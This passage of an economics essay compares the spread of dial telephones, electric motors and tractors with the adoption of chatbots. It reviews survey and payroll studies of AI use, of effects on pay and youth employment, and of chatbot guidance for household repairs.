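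Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that people had compiled on a genealogy website to follow women who changed their names when they married. They compared more than 27,000 operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. Their 2022 draft reports that operators whose city changed to dial were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone-company operators ten years later, a reduction of about a third. This implies that only about a quarter would have stayed in the job without the change to dial, since many women left work when they married or had children.

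The older operators lost the most. Those over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job a decade later. Among operators of all ages who were still working, more had moved to lower-paid occupations than in cities without the change. The census was taken only every ten years, so these figures miss anyone who lost her job and found an equally good one before the next census.

Young women who reached working age after the change did much better. About 2% of the jobs held by their group had gone, but they were as likely to be employed as young women had been before the change. More of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not previously employed secretaries. In their 2022 draft, Feigenbaum and Gross also found that newspaper advertisements for typists and waitresses rose by about 20% after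 a city's change. They conclude that employers found new uses for workers who had become available.

This recovery depended on the local economy. Employment fell after the change in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, and new jobs for young women were scarcer in manufacturing cities. Operators were also a small share of all workers, and offices across the country were hiring more women. If AI took over many occupations at the same time, fewer of the people affected could move into a related one.

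### Factories and countries

The economist Paul David described a similar delay in factories in a 1990 paper on the dynamo and the computer. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and it took about another twenty years for them to reach half. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, which were connected to the machines by belts. Many owners at first just replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which gained them little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Few owners made these changes until the old building had worn out.

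AT&T had a similar problem with its exchanges, although it could plan the whole system from one office. A factory owner had to work out a new layout with few examples to copy.

In 2010, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, took to reach 166 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but newer technologies arrived much sooner than older ones. The 45 years are the wait before a technology reaches a country, whereas the 40 years for the tractor are the time it took to spread within one.

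Gross suggests that new technology reaches poorer countries late partly because companies develop it for richer ones and then have to adapt it. An app can reach most countries the day it is released, but it may not work equally well in all of them. GPT-5.4's advice on phone repairs, for example, was safe much less often in Bangla than in English.

### An assistant on a phone people already own

Chatbots have spread much faster than tractors or dial telephones did, partly because of the cost of equipment. A farmer had to buy a tractor, and AT&T had to rebuild each exchange, but most people who could use a repair assistant already have a phone with a camera. They also don't have to wait for old equipment to wear out. A farmer who bought a Fordson in 1924 could not upgrade it to a Farmall a year later, but a company can improve an assistant for all its users overnight. Headsets, connected meters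 and repair robots would bring back some of the old delays, because companies would have to make them and users would have to buy them.

Quality can still hold an assistant back, as it did the tractor on corn farms that still needed horses. If a chatbot can guide a householder through four fifths of a boiler repair but not the work on the gas valve, the householder still needs an engineer. Most of the engineer's fee may be for the visit, in which case the assistant is worth much less than four fifths of the fee. Assistants might spread quickly for some jobs, such as fixing taps and replacing phone batteries, and hardly at all for others until they can cover the missing steps.

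The cost of labour also matters, as it did for tractors. In the earlier example of a dripping tap, where a plumber would charge $200, attempting the repair was worthwhile if the chance of success was above 36%. If the plumber charged $100, the chance would have to be above 60%. A repair assistant is therefore less useful where tradespeople are cheap, even if everyone there has a phone.

Householders have little to reorganise. Someone with a dripping tap can try an assistant once without changing anything else, and ask a plumber next time. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a distinction between "point solutions", which fit into existing work, and "system solutions", which require changes around them. For a household repair, an assistant is usually a point solution. A plumbing firm that wanted to send guided novices to its customers would need a system solution, with changes to how it trains and pays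 people, who checks the work, which parts go in the van and what its insurance covers. Like the factory owners who kept their shafts and belts, the firm might gain little from giving its present staff a chatbot if it changed nothing else.

AT&T took a long time to build trust in automatic exchanges. Its engineers had to persuade local managers that the exchanges were reliable, and it used demonstrations, radio announcements and films to teach customers to dial. Callers found out within seconds whether they had reached the right person, but a householder may not learn for months that a joint was badly sealed. Trust in an assistant could therefore grow slowly for dangerous jobs, or grow too fast after a few repairs that went well by luck.

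Rules can also delay adoption after a technology works. AT&T needed approval to change its prices, and a firm that sells electrical or gas work needs licensed workers. Fewer of these rules apply to free advice for householders, except in places such as Queensland that reserve even small electrical jobs for professionals.

The number of people with an assistant may therefore be a poor measure of how much assistants have changed repair work. In 1940 only 23% of farms had a tractor, but tractors provided 65% of the pulling power. Repair assistants could easily show the opposite pattern, with one on nearly every phone but engineers still repairing most boilers.

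## How fast chatbots are spreading and what people use them for

AI is common in American workplaces, but it takes up little of the working day. By August 2026, 40.5% of employed adults under 65 used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) for their jobs, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. This use accounted for only 5.3% of all working hours. By contrast, tractors did a large share of the work even though few people owned them.

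### Users, workers and firms

Estimates of how many people or firms use AI range from 18% to 69%, mainly because they count different things. The Harvard tracker, by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, is based on surveys of Americans aged 18 to 64. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* adds figures on how often people use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports the Census Bureau's estimate for firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts businesses that pay for an AI product.

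| Group | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US adults who use generative AI at all | 60.8% | August 2026 |
| US adults who use it every week | about 55% | May 2026 |
| US adults who use it every day | about 15% | May 2026 |
| US workers who use it for their job | 40.5% | August 2026 |
| US firms that use AI (Census Bureau) | about 18% | end of 2025 |
| US businesses that pay for AI | over 50% | September 2026 |
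| Firms in four countries that use AI (executives' answers) | 69% | published February 2026 |

The weekly and daily shares follow from the Stanford lab's figures. The lab puts adoption at 62% in May 2026 and reports that nearly 90% of users turn to AI every week, but only a quarter do so every day.

The St. Louis Fed's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) gives the tracker's question for workers as "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Both someone who uses ChatGPT all day and someone who once tidied up an email with it can answer yes. Surveys also disagree about whether use at work is rising. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that one recent survey found a fall, while two others found continued growth.

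Survey wording also affects the figures for firms. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A plumbing firm that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The 18% figure was collected after the change, so the share of firms using AI in production itself was presumably lower.

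Large firms also count for more in some surveys than in others. Suppose that 90 firms have 5 workers each and 10 firms have 500 each, and that 9 of the small firms and 8 of the large ones use AI. Then 17% of firms use AI, but those firms employ 74% of the workers. The St. Louis Fed's figure seems to come from customers of Ramp, which sells expense cards and software, and those customers may be quicker than most firms to buy other new software.

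The best-known figures for countries outside the United States come from OpenAI. ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, up from 900 million in February, and more than 100 million of them paid, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg story. India has more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

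### Faster than the personal computer

Generative AI reached about 44% of American workers in a third of the time that personal computers took, according to the Harvard tracker. Stanford HAI puts adoption at close to 53% of the population within three years, also faster than the PC or the internet. The comparison somewhat favors chatbots, because most people already had the equipment to use one.

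Growth has slowed. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, found that use among adults had risen by 10 percentage points in a year, to 54.6%. Over roughly the next year it rose by only 6 points. If adoption follows a logistic curve, as the tractor's did, its log-odds rose at a rate of 0.40 a year in the first period and 0.25 in the second. Going from 10% to 90% adoption would take 11 years at the faster rate and about 17 at the slower one, compared with about 40 for tractors. The slowdown could also mean that adoption will level off well below 100%.

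Growth in use at work may have paused. The survey behind the tracker found use at about 41% of workers in November 2025, almost the same as in August 2026. If the share did reach 44%, it presumably did so between those dates, though differences of a few points may be noise.

### How-to questions and photographs

Repair advice falls within one of the most common uses of chatbots. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Practical guidance includes how-to advice, tutoring and health advice. How-to advice alone accounted for about 8.5% of conversations, the fourth-largest of 23 narrower categories, according to *How2Everything* (2026). That paper estimates that ChatGPT handles tens to hundreds of millions of how-to exchanges a day.

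The share depends heavily on whose conversations researchers count. *How2Everything* found that how-to advice made up 5.5% of one public collection of chats and 3.4% of another. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which used one of these collections, found that practical guidance as a whole made up 14.7% of Australian conversations, compared with 28.8% in OpenAI's global data. The public chats come from open websites rather than from ChatGPT itself, so the gap may reflect who visits those sites more than how Australians use chatbots. A later study with the same title as the original, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), analysed conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found a breakdown close to OpenAI's.

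None of these studies has a separate category for physical repair, and how-to advice presumably also covers printer settings and tax forms. But even if only one how-to question in a hundred were about a broken object, people would be asking ChatGPT hundreds of thousands of such questions a day, possibly millions.

A closer estimate may be possible. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) points to a download that sorts messages by work activity, using O*NET, the American government's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. However, O*NET covers paid work, not household chores. Bick, Blandin and colleagues also warn in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) that measures based on chat logs tend to put too many conversations under generic activities. For example, a question about a dripping tap might be classified as giving advice.

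Requests to analyse an image made up only 0.6% of conversations in the 2025 study. That figure probably misses many repair questions that came with photographs. Someone who sends a photograph of some pipes usually wants to know what to do, so software that gives each message one topic might classify it as how-to advice.

By August 2026, "multimedia" had reached 7.8% of messages, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). This category includes making, analysing and retrieving images and other media. It grew after OpenAI released a new image generator in April, so much of the increase probably came from people making pictures rather than sending photos of things they wanted to repair.

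Many people speak to chatbots, which matters when their hands are wet or holding a torch. About 250 million people a week, roughly a fifth of all ChatGPT users, were using its voice mode by November 2026, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes an interview with an OpenAI product lead. That figure includes people who only dictate their messages.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

If chatbots affect pay, the effect should appear early in jobs that are mostly reading and writing. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, studied 11 such occupations in Denmark, including accounting, teaching and software development. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours.

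Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in pay among people who used chatbots with the change among similar people who didn't:

effect = (users' pay after − users' pay before) − (others' pay after − others' pay before)

If chatbot users' pay rises from 100 to 106 and other people's from 95 to 101, the effect is 6 − 6 = 0, although users earned more throughout. Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates for earnings and hours centred on zero and were precise enough to rule out average effects above 2%. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect even among people who used chatbots daily and reported large gains in productivity.

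Workers did say that chatbots saved them time, and 85% of users put that time into other tasks. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking the AI's output. This extra work may explain why recorded hours didn't fall. The American tracker also shows time savings, estimated at 2.1% of all working hours. That is about two hours a week for each worker who uses AI, if users work 40-hour weeks.

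Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers' did, but there were too few of them to raise the average. People who try new tools early may also be more inclined to change jobs, so the chatbots may not have caused these moves.

The records stop in December 2024, so the study is good evidence about the first two years of chatbots, but not about the much more capable models and agents that came later.

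### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

American payroll records up to June 2026 show a larger change, though only among the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed records for between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could do their tasks.

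Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure is that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

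By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to assist them. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and the study found no sign of widespread job losses.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for differences in education between occupations, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. Higher interest rates are another possible cause, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

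The Danish study provides the best evidence against blaming AI. Young workers lost ground in exposed occupations in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut back on young workers more than others did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that comparing firms that adopt AI with those that don't can miss its effect. If an accountancy firm without AI stops hiring juniors because it expects AI to reduce its need for them soon, then AI has reduced hiring at both kinds of firm, and the difference between them could be zero. Firms that adopt AI early may also be growing faster for other reasons.

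AI plausibly caused part of the American shortfall, but neither study shows how much. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. On average, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

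### Looking for an effect on repairs

We can't learn much about plumbers, electricians and mechanics from these studies. None of the 11 Danish occupations is a manual trade. The ADP sample covers only full-time employees and includes few firms with under 10 workers, but many tradespeople are self-employed or work for very small firms. Neither study measures what households spend on do-it-yourself work, how often they call a repair firm or how many parts they buy.

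Any effect might still be too small to detect, even with good data. Suppose that a fifth of calls to plumbers are for jobs a novice could do with guidance, that 60% of households use a chatbot, and that chatbots replace one in ten of those households' easy calls. Plumbers would lose 1.2% of their calls (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.1). A mild winter with fewer burst pipes could easily reduce calls by more than that.

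The obvious statistics would also be hard to interpret. Sales of spare parts rise when guided repairs succeed, but also when a chatbot misdiagnoses the fault, as Gemini apparently did with the tumble dryer. Failed attempts can lead to extra calls to professionals. Employment in the trades could grow for reasons unrelated to repair advice, such as young people training as electricians because they can't find office work.

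Repair firms' records of calls, sorted by type of job, would better test whether chatbot guidance is changing who does repairs. Householders with a chatbot can fix many dripping taps but should still call an engineer about a gas valve. If guidance is having an effect, calls about taps should fall relative to calls about gas, especially where most people use chatbots. The weather and house sales affect both kinds of call, so comparing the two would remove some of their influence.

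### Slow organisations or missing abilities

Many economists think chatbots have had small effects so far because organisations need time to adapt. Firms first spend money on training and new procedures, and the gains come later. Humlum and Vestergaard compare chatbots with the early computer, which the economist Robert Solow said in 1987 was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Their survey fits this explanation. About 7% of workers used chatbots daily where employers did nothing about them, compared with 28% where employers encouraged their use, supplied a company chatbot and trained people. Part of that difference may be because employers with keen staff are more likely to buy them chatbots.

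Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, dismisses this explanation as "cope", an excuse for what the models can't do. Borrowing a point from the researcher Steven Byrnes, he notes that skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly, and that companies hire people all the time. He argues that an AI with a human worker's abilities should be easier to take on than a person, because it could read a company's files in minutes, and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself instead of risking a bad hire. He expects companies would pay trillions of dollars a year for such workers. At the time, he put AI developers' revenue at about one ten-thousandth of what the world's knowledge workers earn.

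He thinks the main thing models lack is the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner where one guest was a biologist who had to judge whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. Another guest, an AI researcher, said it would be easy to train a model for that. But no laboratory would build a new training system for every small judgement its staff make, and a person can learn each one from a little feedback.

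The comparison with hiring is imperfect because firms are already organised around people. An employee can hold a licence, sign for a delivery and take responsibility for a mistake. Skilled immigrants don't always fit in at once either, since an electrician who changes country may have to requalify. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of ability, because an AI that did a $500 job for $5 would add very little revenue.

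Patel's argument is about AI that can do a whole job. It is less convincing for tools that do only part of a job, because people have to reorganize the rest of the work around them. Missing abilities and slow adaptation can therefore both delay adoption, as with the early tractor, which spread slowly because of its limits on corn farms.

The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index help separate the two explanations, because the AI could try them without any firm reorganising first. Claude Fable 5 still failed on about 84% of them in July 2026, which is good evidence for Patel's side on whole projects. On the other side, Bick and colleagues find that within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use generative AI. If it helps some people, others doing almost the same work could probably benefit too, though they may have tried it and found it not worth the trouble.

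A trial could settle that last point by giving a random half of the non-users training and a good assistant, then measuring their output. If they gained as much as existing users, slow adoption would be holding back the benefits, but if they gained almost nothing, they had a good reason not to bother.

New firms offer another test because they have no old procedures to change. If slow reorganisation is the main obstacle, they should soon match established competitors' output with far fewer staff. If they still need nearly as many people, the models are the problem. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger and more productive firms use AI more, which slightly favours slow reorganisation as the explanation, but firms that use AI more don't necessarily need fewer people.

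Following firms that keep using the same model for several years would also help. If their gains keep growing, they are still learning how to use it. If the gains level off within months and rise only when a better model replaces the old one, the model's ability is limiting the gains.

Any effect of chatbots may show up sooner in household repair than in office work, because householders have little to reorganise. If chatbots can already guide novices through many common repairs, calls to professionals about the easiest jobs should start to fall within a few years. If those calls don't fall, householders' caution could be the reason, but slow organisations couldn't be.
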